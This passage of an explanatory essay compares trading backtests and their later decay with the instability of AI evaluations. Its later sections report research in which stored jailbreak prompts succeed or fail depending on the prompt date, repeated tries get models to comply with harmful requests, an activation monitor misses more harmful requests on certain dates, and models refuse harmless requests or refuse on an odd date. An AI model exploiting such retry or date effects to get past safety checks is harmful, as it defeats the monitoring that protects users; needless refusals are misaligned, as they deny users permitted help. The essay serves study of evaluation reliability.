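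Luck alone could also have produced about 30 winners. A test that wrongly passes one worthless strategy in twenty would pass 36 out of 720. This comparison is rough because many of the strategies are nearly identical and would pass or fail together. Most of them also earned less than staying invested, so fewer than 36 should have passed by luck, and a few of the winners may reflect a real effect.

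An academic study of the American market by Hubert Dichtl (2018), which corrected for the number of rules tried, was more favourable to timing. According to LeCompte's summary in *Seasonal, Technical and Fundamental S&P 500 Index Timing Tests*, Dichtl assumed a cost of 0.25% for each switch between shares and bills. He tested 4,096 calendar strategies, one for each possible choice of months in which to hold shares (2¹²), as well as 18 strategies based on economic and valuation data and 24 technical strategies based on past prices or trading volume. To correct for data snooping (the selection effect from trying many rules on the same data), he used a test that compares the best rule's advantage with the best that chance would produce among all the rules tried.

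| Period | Monthly Sharpe ratio, buy-and-hold | Monthly Sharpe ratio, best technical rule | Averages used by that rule | Best calendar strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–2014 | 0.09 | 0.15 | Price, 2 and 12 months | Hold shares in every month except September |
| 1966–2014 | 0.08 | 0.15 | Volume-based, 2 and 12 months | Hold shares from November to April |
| 2000–2014 | 0.05 | 0.23 | Price, 1 and 9 months | Hold in March, April and October–December; avoid January, February, June and September |

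No calendar strategy or economic forecast passed the corrected test in any period. The best calendar strategy changed with the window, as it would if the search were fitting noise. It held shares in January in two of the periods and avoided them that month in the other. The best technical rule in each period was a crossover of a short moving average and a longer one. It passed in all three periods, though only modestly in the two longer ones. Its lead was largest in 2000–2014, which contains two of the four severe slumps.

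This is the best evidence here that some trend rules have a real advantage, but the correction covers only the rules Dichtl tried himself. When he limited the calendar strategies to a few already published by others, some became significant for 2000–2014. Earlier searches had already selected those few, so the smaller count of attempts was misleading. LeCompte points out that the same objection applies to the 24 technical rules. He adds that a cost of 0.25% is very low for the early decades and high for recent ones.

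### Forecasts of the equity premium

Dichtl's 18 economic strategies belong to a larger literature on forecasting the equity premium, the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined the variables that economists had proposed, such as dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. They used American data up to 2005, starting in 1871 for some yearly series and 1927 for monthly ones. At each date they made a forecast from earlier data only, then compared its errors with those of a very simple alternative, the average premium up to that date:

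out-of-sample R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of the historical average)

A negative value means an investor would have forecast better by ignoring the variable. Most of the variables did poorly. For many, the earlier evidence had depended on the years up to the oil shock of 1973–75, and especially on the shock itself. Most had performed badly in the 30 years after the shock, even in-sample. Even when Welch and Goyal tested the variables on their most favourable unbroken run of out-of-sample years, they had difficulty finding robust significance for many of them.

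Cochrane and others objected that out-of-sample tests have less power because each forecast uses only part of the data. Such a test can miss a relationship that a test on the whole record would find. Welch and Goyal accept this for a researcher who is sure that her model is correct and stable. But the stability of the relationship is in dispute, and an out-of-sample test is one way to check it. They also observe that the forecasts failed late in the record, not early. If too little data were the problem, the early forecasts should have been the worst, because they used the fewest years of data.

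The latest update, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024), tested the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones from 26 papers on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, although the samples still included the years those papers had used. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A few did reasonably well both in-sample and out of sample.

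An earlier version of the work, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, uses data to 2020 and shows how unsteady the relationships are. It lists 54 tests (some variables appear more than once), with a separate slope for each half of the data. In 19 of the 54, the slope changes sign, meaning that a variable that was high before good years in one half was high before bad years in the other. The slope for the ratio of earnings to prices keeps its sign but drops from 0.97 to 0.04.

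If all the variables were noise, about 27 slopes should have changed sign. Only 19 did, but this may not mean much, because economists published these variables after seeing them work, which makes the halves more likely to agree. A few variables do look dependable. The ratio of business investment to capital, which Cochrane proposed in 1991, has a slope of −2.17 in one half and −0.93 in the other, and it beat the historical average out of sample. Growth in consumer spending also beat the historical average, with slopes of −3.46 and −4.78 in one of its yearly tests.

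### Different holding periods

These comparisons all divide the record by date, but a few studies vary the length of the test window instead. In *Market Timing with Moving Averages Over the Very Long Run*, LeCompte summarises a related paper by Zakamulin, which tested timing rules on the S&P Composite from 1860 to 2009 with a cost of 0.25% per trade. Over the full period, the rules earned lower average returns than buy-and-hold but generally had better Sharpe ratios. Over five or ten years, a timer was about as likely to have a worse Sharpe ratio than buy-and-hold as a better one. The average win was larger than the average loss, and the odds of winning improved over longer horizons.

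A steady advantage would have given the timer better than even odds. If her true Sharpe ratio were always 0.10 higher and returns followed a bell curve, she would win about 62% of five-year periods and 67% of ten-year ones. Roughly even odds with larger wins better fit a rule that loses a little in most years and gains a lot in a rare slump. A 150-year record contains only 15 separate ten-year periods, so the odds are uncertain.

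Returns also depend on how often the investor trades, apart from how long she follows the rule. *Simple Market Timing with Moving Averages* (Ilomäki, Laurila and McAleer, 2018) compared several trading frequencies. On average, returns were higher when the investor traded less often, and at the lowest frequencies they approached those of buy-and-hold. Volatility was about 30% below buy-and-hold at every frequency. An investor who was in the market half the time at random would get the same reduction without any skill, because halving the variance reduces the standard deviation to √0.5, or 71%, of the original. But she would also give up about half of the equity premium, whereas the investor who timed the market infrequently kept most of her return.

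For individual American shares, the holding period seems to matter much less. Lim, Wang and Yao (2018), in *Time-Series Momentum in Nearly 100 Years of Stock Returns*, used data from 1927 to 2017 to test whether a share's own past return predicts its later return. They found strong momentum that was not specific to particular sub-periods, company sizes, holding periods or regions, but did depend on the state of the market and investor sentiment. A result can therefore be stable across sub-periods and still depend on conditions, if each sub-period contains a mixture of them.

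### Noise, changed conditions or selection

A trading rule may beat the market in one sub-period and not in another because of chance, because market conditions differed, or because the rule never worked and someone picked it for its results in the first period. Splitting the record by date can't show which explanation is right, because any of the three could produce the gap.

To check whether noise could explain a difference between sub-periods, a researcher can fix the rule and calculate how much its results should differ if nothing changed. The 22% chance calculated for Zakamulin's two halves comes from this kind of check, so the difference between them is weak evidence that trend rules stopped working. The late failures that Welch and Goyal found are harder to attribute to noise.

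When market conditions change over the record, a researcher should sort the results by condition instead of by date. Zakamulin measured his rules separately in rising and falling markets and found that they tended to beat buy-and-hold in the falling ones. Suppose that a rule beats buy-and-hold by ten percentage points a year in falling markets and trails it by four in rising ones. If rising markets last twice as long as falling ones, the rule comes out 0.7 points a year ahead overall. If they last four times as long, it comes out 1.2 points behind, although only the mix of markets has changed. The researcher should name the condition in advance, because if she tries enough of them she will find one that fits the results. The condition is also harder for an investor to use, because she learns that a market was falling only after it has fallen.

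Testing whether a rule's success came from selection requires data that played no part in choosing the rule. If a rule fails on data from after its publication, it may always have been a fluke, or traders may have read about it and competed the profit away. Earlier data avoid this ambiguity. Geczy and Samonov (2013), in *212 Years of Price Momentum*, assembled American security prices from 1801 to 1926 and used them to test a momentum strategy (buying recent winners and selling recent losers) that researchers had discovered in data from after 1927. Nobody could have tuned the strategy to those 126 years or traded on the published finding during them. The profits were positive and statistically significant, which is strong evidence that selection does not fully explain the original result.

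In the same study, Geczy and Samonov also sorted their results by market conditions. They found that when the market changed direction, the strategy was still positioned for the old direction, which reduced its profits. After a long rise, for example, the recent winners tend to be the shares that move most with the market, and these fall the most when it turns. A researcher who had tested only a few years around a turning point might have concluded that the strategy was worthless.

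## Trading strategies re-tested on longer periods and in live use

Anyone can check a published backtest by running the same strategy on data its designers did not use. Geczy and Samonov used older prices, but most follow-up studies use later prices or more companies, or look at what happened after investors put money into the strategy. Results can weaken on new data even when the original test covered a long period. Pairs trading, a bet that two shares that usually move together will converge after drifting apart, looked profitable over 40 years of daily data. Li and colleagues cite a later study that extended the record to 48 years and found that profits had declined.

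### Trading agents built on language models

Some researchers have built trading agents from language models. These agents read news, company reports and recent prices, and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. Many tests of these agents have been short, and the four shortest that Li and colleagues list also used fewer than ten different shares each. Li and colleagues re-examined two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, using a testing system they built called FINSABER.

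Li and colleagues first repeated an earlier test on four well-known shares, covering 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. Earlier studies had not given their exact trading costs or risk-free rate, so they assumed a standard broker's commission and a rate of 3%. They ran FinMem with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

| Share | FinMem, originally reported | FinMem, GPT-4o mini | FinMem, GPT-4o | Buy-and-hold |
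|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

On Tesla, the Sharpe ratio fell from 2.68 to 0.93 and 0.40. The test window can't explain the drop, because the dates were the same. The assumed risk-free rate can't either, because the total return, which doesn't depend on that rate, fell from 62% to 20% and 5%. The choice of language model seems to matter a great deal, and luck probably does too. Over six months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the 95% range around the original 2.68 is about −0.1 to 5.4.

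Li and colleagues then tested the same four shares from 2004, or from the earliest available data, to the start of 2024, using two-year windows that started a year apart. On Tesla, FinMem scored 0.64 and buy-and-hold 0.63. FinMem's score was only 0.29 lower than the 0.93 it had achieved with the same model, GPT-4o mini, over the original six months. Buy-and-hold changed much more, from −0.34 to 0.63. Tesla's shares had lost 20% in the original six months, so any strategy that didn't hold them the whole time had an advantage. ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, scored 0.60 over those months. FinMem's lead on Tesla therefore disappeared mainly because the longer period included years when holding Tesla brought good returns.

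On Netflix, FinMem scored 0.29 over the long period, against 0.62 for buy-and-hold. It did significantly worse than buy-and-hold on Amazon and Microsoft, but the difference on Tesla was not statistically significant. FinAgent earned the highest average return on Tesla, 60% a year against 38% for buy-and-hold, but it took more risk, so its Sharpe ratio was slightly lower.

Li and colleagues also argue that adding two months to the original test can overturn its result. FinMem's reported return on Microsoft was a gain of 23% over the six months to April 2023 but a loss of 22% over the eight months to June. The second figure comes from another team's run of FinMem, in a paper about a rival agent called FinCon, which weakens the comparison. The two runs must have differed before the extra months began, because a single run that was up 23% in April and down 22% in June would have lost about 37%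 in between, and the largest fall from a peak in the eight-month run was 29%.

Four famous shares are a biased sample, since companies like Tesla and Amazon became famous partly because their shares had risen so much. To test more widely, Li and colleagues chose shares each year from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the stock market. One method picked five at random, and others picked shares that had recently risen or had the steadiest prices.

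With random picks, which covered 91 companies over the twenty years, buy-and-hold scored 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. With recent risers, the figures were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. Buy-and-hold's lead over each agent was statistically significant with all three selection methods (p < 0.02), though the p-values may be too low because shares tend to rise and fall together within a year.

The agents did best with stocks that had recently risen, where FinAgent returned 14% a year against 10% for buy-and-hold. After Li and colleagues removed the part of FinAgent's return due to the overall market, 6.6 percentage points a year remained (p = 0.35). They interpret this as a lack of skill, but the p-value implies a standard error of about seven points, so the data are also compatible with considerable skill.

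Testing over a longer period removed FinMem's lead on Tesla, mostly because buy-and-hold did better. Testing a wider choice of shares lowered the results for every strategy. Buy-and-hold averaged 0.57 on the four famous shares and only 0.32 on random ones, yet FinMem fell further behind it, by 0.57 on the random shares compared with 0.33 on Netflix. These effects aren't perfectly separate, because the wider test also used one-year windows. Testing many shares over the original six months would show how much the choice of shares matters by itself.

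Li and colleagues also sorted their results by market regime, calling a year a bull market if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, a bear market if it fell by at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. Buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61 in bull years and −0.28 in bear years. FinAgent scored 0.12 and −0.38, and FinMem −0.19 and −0.97. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too bold when they fall. The evidence that they are too bold in falling markets is thin, because only 2008 meets the definition of a bear year (the index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022). Still, FinAgent trailed buy-and-hold in all three regimes, so a different mix of these years would not have put it ahead, whereas it could have put a moving-average rule ahead.

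The way share prices respond to news can also depend on the market regime. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, give the example of unexpectedly strong job figures, which can lift share prices when inflation is falling but lower them when the economy is overheating and investors fear higher interest rates. They also describe news about the trades of Cathie Wood, a fund manager. Before 2022, this news tended to accompany gains in the shares of fast-growing companies, but in 2022–2023 the link weakened or reversed. An agent tuned on news from before 2022 would have learned a relationship that no longer held.

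The training text of a language model with a 2023 cutoff may cover Tesla's rise and the crash of 2008, so in a long backtest the model could partly reproduce outcomes it is supposed to predict. Li and colleagues could not rule this out, but they point out that such leakage would help the agents, which makes the agents' poor results more convincing. The risk of leakage also means that older data, which worked so well for Geczy and Samonov, can't cleanly test a language model. Only events after the model's training ended are safely out-of-sample. Both OpenAI models date from 2024, and newer ones may trade better.

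### Strategies sold by investment banks

Investment banks sell trading strategies that follow fixed rules, and a backtest is often the main evidence a buyer sees. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their results after launch. They drew the 215 from a database of about 3,000, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio in live use.

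If nothing but noise separated the two periods, about half of the strategies should have matched or beaten their backtests, so 18 of 215 is strong evidence of a general decline. A single strategy provides much less. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6, so the difference between a strategy's two ratios has a standard error of about:

√(1/10.7 + 1/4.6) = 0.56

A fall from 1.20 to 0.31 is only 1.6 standard errors, so the 18 strategies that matched or beat their backtests may have been lucky rather than better. If every strategy's true ratio had fallen from 1.20 to 0.31, about 12 of the 215 would have matched or beaten their backtests by luck, and about 54 would have had negative live ratios. The actual counts, 18 and 65, are fairly close to these.

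Suhonen and his colleagues mainly suspected overfitting, in which a designer adjusts a strategy until it fits chance patterns in past data. The more rules and settings a strategy has, the easier it is to overfit. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* reports that the Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest.

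For selection alone to raise a ratio measured over 10.7 years by 0.89, a designer would have to pick the best of roughly 300 independent versions of each strategy. This follows from the formula for the best of many tries, which requires E[max] to be 0.89 × √10.7, or about 2.9. A computer can test 300 versions quickly, but versions of one strategy are usually so similar that the designer would need many more. Overfitting could still explain much of the decline, but it would be surprising if nothing else contributed. LeCompte suggests that markets may have adapted to the strategies. Conditions may also have been unusually good during the backtests.

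### Overfitting or a favourable period

Suppose a strategy returned 12% in the year before its launch and 3% in the year after. If the nine-point drop came from fitting the strategy to noise, similar strategies should not have had the same drop. But if their returns fell from 10% to 2%, most of the drop would be due to worse conditions in the second year, because the strategy's lead over its peers shrank by only one point.

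Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, compared returns before and after launch for 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions marketed to large investors. After Liu adjusted the strategies to the same level of risk, their average return above the risk-free rate fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. If one strategy's backtested return was ten points higher than another's, its return fell about nine points more after launch. This extra drop was only 3.8 points when Liu measured returns against a market index for the same kind of asset, and nearly the same when Liu measured them against the average of similar strategies.

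Strategies with strong backtests lost more than those with weaker ones, but this extra loss was about 58% smaller after Liu adjusted for market conditions. The percentage is the reduction in a regression slope, from −0.896 to −0.377, and does not mean that market conditions caused 58% of the average decline.

Some of the reduction may also come from a change of units. Liu rescaled the raw returns to a volatility of 10% a year but, by the definitions in the paper, did not rescale the returns measured against an index or peers. If most strategies had a volatility below 10%, this mismatch alone would make the slope smaller. Most of the original slope is regression to the mean, since a more normal year tends to follow an exceptionally good one whether or not anybody launches a strategy in between. In a simpler version of the regression, the slope was −0.80, and simulations with no change at launch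 produced slopes of −0.70 to −0.74.

A more direct test is to sort the strategies by how well similar ones had been doing before launch, compared with those peers' long-run average. After launch, the fifth of strategies launched when their peers were weakest improved by about 0.8 percentage points a year, while the two-fifths launched when their peers were strongest lost about 3.5 to 4.5 points. The margins of error are wide, but overfitting in one strategy should have little effect on its peers' performance, so this pattern is good evidence that the period matters. The peer average includes some backtests, which could also be overfitted, but Liu's main results barely changed when the average included only strategies already in live use.

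Another regression that Liu offers as support seems to show the opposite. Liu defines decay as the live return minus the backtested return, so a negative number means the strategy did worse live. The positive coefficient Liu found therefore means that strategies launched in strong conditions lost less ground to their peers, but Liu interprets it to mean they lost more.

Overfitting and a favourable test period need different remedies. A designer can reduce overfitting by trying fewer versions of a strategy or holding back some data for testing. Neither helps if all the data come from good years, because even a simple, untuned strategy would look too good. An investor can guard against a favourable period by comparing the strategy with similar ones over the same dates, or by looking for a backtest that includes bad years.

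Liu did not rule out overfitting. Liu checked whether institutions had launched each strategy just after its best months, and found that returns before launch were no higher than at random points in the preceding three years. This check would miss a strategy tuned on its whole backtest, because the tuning would have improved all of those months about equally. Outsiders can't check the data because it belongs to the asset manager that employs Liu.

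The result also applies only in part to the 215 strategies that Suhonen and his colleagues studied. Liu compared single years, which can easily be unusually good or bad. A ten-year backtest averages over several kinds of market conditions, so a favourable test period should explain less of the later decline in performance, and overfitting may explain more.

### When other investors react

A strategy can also stop working because people find out about it. If a researcher correctly shows that a certain kind of share is underpriced, investors who read the paper buy those shares, the price rises, and later buyers earn less. David McLean, a finance professor, gave this explanation of his findings to Fortune (2012). The original result may therefore have been true and free of overfitting, even if the strategy stopped working after publication.

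Published AI tests can lose their value in a similar way as their questions age, because developers and attackers react to them.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used the delay between the end of a study's data and its publication to separate overfitting from investors' reaction to the research. They collected 97 measures that earlier studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. For each measure, they simulated buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. Overfitting should reduce the return as soon as the original data end, but most investors could not react until publication, on average 56 months later.

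The strategies returned an average of 0.58% a month in the original data. Their average return was 26% lower between the end of those data and the papers' publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-percentage-point difference to investors who learned from the papers. They consider this a minimum, because some investors probably read drafts before publication.

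Trading records support their explanation. After publication, investors traded the shares concerned more heavily. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had already bet more against shares that scored badly on the measures than against those that scored well, and this gap roughly tripled after publication. Returns to a newly published strategy began to move with those of other published strategies and largely stopped moving with those of unpublished ones. One would expect this if the same investors had started trading on all the published strategies.

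McLean and Pontiff also considered whether returns fell only because the dates were later, since trading had become cheaper and such returns had been shrinking generally. They compared each strategy with the average of all the strategies in the same month, which removes any shared trend. Returns after publication were still 53% lower. In the first year after the original data ended, returns were about as high as before, which is hard to explain if overfitting was the main cause of the decline, though a single year is a noisy measure.

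McLean and Pontiff's own estimates changed a good deal with the sample. In their May 2013 draft, which covered 82 measures, the decline in returns was only about 10% before publication and 35% after it. The estimated effect of publication changed less, from 25 percentage points in the draft to 32 in the final version.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found more support for overfitting. They reconstructed 72 published strategies and kept the 60 that performed reasonably well in the original data. After publication, Sharpe ratios fell by 43% on average. They then looked for characteristics that predicted the largest declines.

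The year of publication alone accounted for 30% of the variation, with newer strategies declining more. This fits either explanation, because later researchers may have searched harder for results and later investors may have reacted faster. Signs of overfitting accounted for another 15%. These included the number of steps needed to calculate a strategy's signal and how much its backtest depended on a few shares or observations. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a strategy added almost nothing.

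These results contradict McLean and Pontiff less than they seem to. Falck and colleagues explained why some strategies declined more than others. If investors reacted about equally to every publication, all returns would fall, but the reaction would explain none of the differences between strategies. The two studies still disagree about how much ease of trading matters, because McLean and Pontiff found lower returns after publication for strategies whose shares were cheaper and less risky to trade.

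Falck and colleagues also tested the strategies in other countries, where the original researchers had not searched. After adjustment for the smaller number of stocks, Sharpe ratios were 25–50% lower than in the original American data. A drop of that size is consistent with overfitting, but it could also arise because some strategies depend on American accounting rules or other local conditions.

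Publication rarely eliminates returns, and it doesn't always lower them. McLean and Pontiff rejected the hypothesis that returns disappeared entirely, and estimated that about 42% of the original return remained on average. They also cite a 2001 study by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman, which found that the returns to momentum had risen in the years after the pair published an influential paper on the strategy in 1993.

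## The same AI model tested on different days and with different questions

A serious objection to comparing AI tests with backtests is that testers can repeat an AI test. Much of the trouble with trading records is that there is only one history, so nobody can run the years 2000 to 2011 again to check a timing rule. Testers can put the same questions to the same AI model a hundred times in an afternoon, or again the next day, to see whether its score depends on the day of the test.

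*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) confirms part of this objection. With every input and setting fixed, the models tested gave character-for-character identical answers in every rerun. Investors never get such an exact repeat. But testers can easily think they have fixed the inputs when they haven't, because many models receive a slightly different prompt every day.

### A prompt that changes at midnight

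Before a model reads a user's question, software called a chat template adds standard text. For many open models, whose files anyone can download, this text includes the current date. Testers don't type the date and usually don't see it. Zahran and colleagues found that none of 11 widely used testing programs holds the date constant by default. They also read 16 research papers that had used models of this kind, and none stated which date the prompts contained.

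To measure the effect, Zahran and colleagues tested six open models on general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and writing code, with 96 questions in each test. The models came from five companies and had 3 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next piece of text, so there was no deliberate randomness. The researchers changed only the date, using nine real dates from 2024 to 2026, and compared the results for all 36 pairs of dates.

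The main measure was churn, the share of questions whose outcome switches between two runs. For the median combination of model and test, 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by only 2.3 percentage points because the switches mostly cancelled out. For one small model, SmolLM3, the outcome switched on 20.5% of the coding questions, but the score moved by only 3.5 points.

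If each switched answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net changes would be about the same size as the actual ones. A churn of 6.6% on 96 questions is about 6.3 answers, so the net change would have a standard deviation of √6.3, or 2.5 answers, which is 2.6 points. Its average size would then be about 2.1 points, close to the actual 2.3. The same calculation for SmolLM3's coding score gives 3.7 points, against the actual 3.5.

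This noise shrinks as testers ask more questions, unlike a real difference between windows. With 1,000 questions and the same churn, the score would typically move by about 0.6 points. For most of these tests, then, the total score on one day is a good guide to the total on another.

The one clear exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which scored 49.0% on following instructions at one plausible date and 72.9% at another. Zahran and colleagues had picked some of the dates because they shifted the model's output the most, but a 24-point gap is still too large to result from answers switching between right and wrong equally often in each direction. At the lower-scoring date, 42 of the 96 attempts never reached a final answer, compared with 28 at the usual date.

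Claims about single questions are much less secure than claims about total scores. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, and 66 outcomes switch on another date, half in each direction. The score is still 75%, but 33 of the 250 failures have been replaced by new ones. A researcher who used the original list of failures to learn what the model can't do would be partly studying the effects of the date. The wording of answers is even less stable, with 38–81% of answers differing between two plausible dates, depending on the model.

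Moving the date by one day changed a median of 4.3% of answers, about the same as changing how many questions the computer processed at once (4.2%). Testers choose that setting, but the date changes by itself.

Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million dates, from any year, for those that disturbed each model the most. When told that it was 17 January 3846, Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on the knowledge test, mostly because it refused to answer. They chose the date using one set of questions and measured the loss on another, so the loss isn't a selection effect. But no one will run a test on that date, and no date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model.

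### Attacks that worked once

Whether a jailbreak succeeds can depend on the date in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 stored jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B when they included the date 26 April 2026. All 786 succeeded again with that date. With each of eight other plausible dates, between 15% and 32% failed. Just over half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them.

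The collection held only successes, so a change of date could only reduce their number. These figures therefore don't show that the model was safer on the other dates. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 attempts succeed on any given day, and that a change of date turns 200 successes into failures and 200 failures into successes. A tester who kept only the first day's successes would see the success rate fall from 100% to 80%, although the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. For the same reason, investors who buy the strategies with the best backtests get lower returns than those backtests showed.

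The selection effect would probably have been even larger if Zahran and colleagues had not left out 206 borderline successes. This matters because developers use collections of successful attacks to check whether a fix has worked. If a company updated its model, re-ran an old list of attacks and found that 20% now failed, it might credit the update with an improvement that could have come from re-running the attacks on a later day alone.

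Results were much steadier in tests that didn't select requests by outcome. Zahran and colleagues gave all six models 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 100 harmful ones. No plausible date significantly changed how often any model refused requests in either set, though a test of this size could miss small changes. The four models that don't reason at length before answering were especially consistent. At least 97% of the harmless requests each one answered on the baseline date also got an answer on every other plausible date.

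Most of the apparent effect of the date on the two reasoning models was ordinary noise. Changing the date switched 10–14% of outcomes, but 8–9% also switched in a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system. For this test, Zahran and colleagues kept the date the same and shuffled only the order in which the computer processed the requests.

The date did affect an activation monitor, a small program that reads a model's internal signals and flags harmful requests. The monitor missed 2.4% of harmful requests at the date used to train it, and 3.7–4.4% at the eight plausible dates that disturbed the model's output most. At nine more ordinary dates it missed 1.4–2.6%, so it was steady on most days but noticeably weaker on a few.

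### Random seeds and temperature

Greedy decoding removes random word choice from an experiment, but chatbots don't usually use it. A setting called the temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. Larsen (2026) varied both in *The Instability of Safety*. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and produced 70,080 answers in total. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

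Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. These percentages are not directly comparable with a churn of 6.6%, because testing across 20 settings gives each request more chances to change label. A request that gets the same label 95% of the time has a 64% chance of getting a different one at least once in 20 tries. Larsen's average stability scores imply that any two settings would disagree on at most about 7% of requests for the most stable model and 13% for the least stable.

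Larsen warns that testers who used different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That could certainly happen with a single request, but it seems unlikely with a total refusal rate. If 13% of 876 labels switched in random directions, the rate would typically move by about one percentage point.

Labels were much less stable at higher temperatures. An average of 7.8% of requests got different labels across the five seeds at a temperature of zero, compared with 19.4% at 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of the five answers 98.7% of the time at zero and 90.3% at 1.0.

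Answers varied even at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and the seed should have made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. This happens because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and a tiny difference early in an answer can change everything after it. The perfect reruns that Zahran and colleagues achieved therefore depend on strict control of the software, which someone testing a company's model over the internet doesn't have. The judge also added noise, labeling five identical answers inconsistently for 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen's label varied at temperature zero.

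Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. People might also disagree about the right response to most of the unstable requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

Even when the total stays steady, a user who keeps trying may get a model to comply. In 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs, the model complied fully at least once in 20 tries. For the median pair of these 454, an attacker would need about two attempts on average.

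### New questions for the same models

Rerunning a test can't show whether its questions still represent what people ask. To study this, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (*SSP-Bench*, 2026) built a system that writes new questions from outside sources, such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents. They compared 24 models' results on the new questions with the same models' results on aiXamine, an established collection of tests.

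They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is +1 if two tests put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For safety, it was −0.016. If the new questions are the better guide, a buyer who chose a model by its rank on the old safety tests would have done about as well as one who picked at random.

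This result mostly reflected what the old safety score measured, rather than the age of the questions. The old score averaged nine tests, and Deniz and colleagues noticed that seven of them measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, while two measured whether its output contains harmful language. A model that often refuses produces little text for the second kind of test to score, and the two kinds of test favoured different models. The new questions measured refusal, and when Deniz and colleagues compared them with the seven refusal tests alone, the correlation rose to 0.670.

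They argue that other safety rankings have the same flaw, but their evidence for this is weaker. Across ten models, the overall score on HELM Safety, another collection of tests, had a correlation of 0.600 with the new safety results, and the refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.511. The old aiXamine average had a correlation of 0.467 on the same ten models, so its near-zero result also depended on which models were compared.

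The old rankings held up better in other areas. The table covers the 14 models with scores in the main results, and the correlations come from those scores. A higher score is better in every row.

| What the test measures | Scores on old questions | Scores on new questions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false statements | 33–84% | 46–93% | 0.8 |
| Answering harmless requests | 67–95% | 68–100% | 0.6 |
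| Protecting private data | 48–91% | 16–54% | 0.3 |
| Safety (all nine old tests) | 86–99% | 52–99% | 0.1 |

The top four models for avoiding false statements stayed the same, in the same order. On safety, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% to 51.7%, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. The old safety scores of 13 of the 14 models were within about seven points of each other, so small differences could move a model several places.

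Deniz and colleagues also generated the new safety questions three times, and the three rankings had an average correlation of about 0.93. Generating new questions by the same method therefore changed the rankings very little. Most of the disagreement between the old and new tests came from differences in question content and scoring.

A model may do worse on newer questions because they are harder, because it had memorised the old ones, or because language and attacks have changed. These causes call for different responses, and few studies separate them.

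### Harder questions

The new questions in *SSP-Bench* were harder partly because Deniz and colleagues kept the ones that many models failed and that best separated strong models from weak ones. The lower scores are therefore not evidence that the models had become less safe.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) compares old and new requests more closely. The original AIR-BENCH, from 2024, drew its risk categories from government rules and company policies. Naphade rewrote all of its requests with the help of AI models, added 21 categories, and gave both versions to the same 14 models. The same judge scored both sets of responses, giving 1 for a full refusal, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for compliance.

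On English requests, the average score was 0.06 lower on the new version than on the old one. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.20 and Kimi K2 lost 0.19, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.03. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions, but on the new one only because filters blocked every request before it reached the model. The other 12 models ranked in broadly similar orders on the two versions, with a correlation of 0.55.

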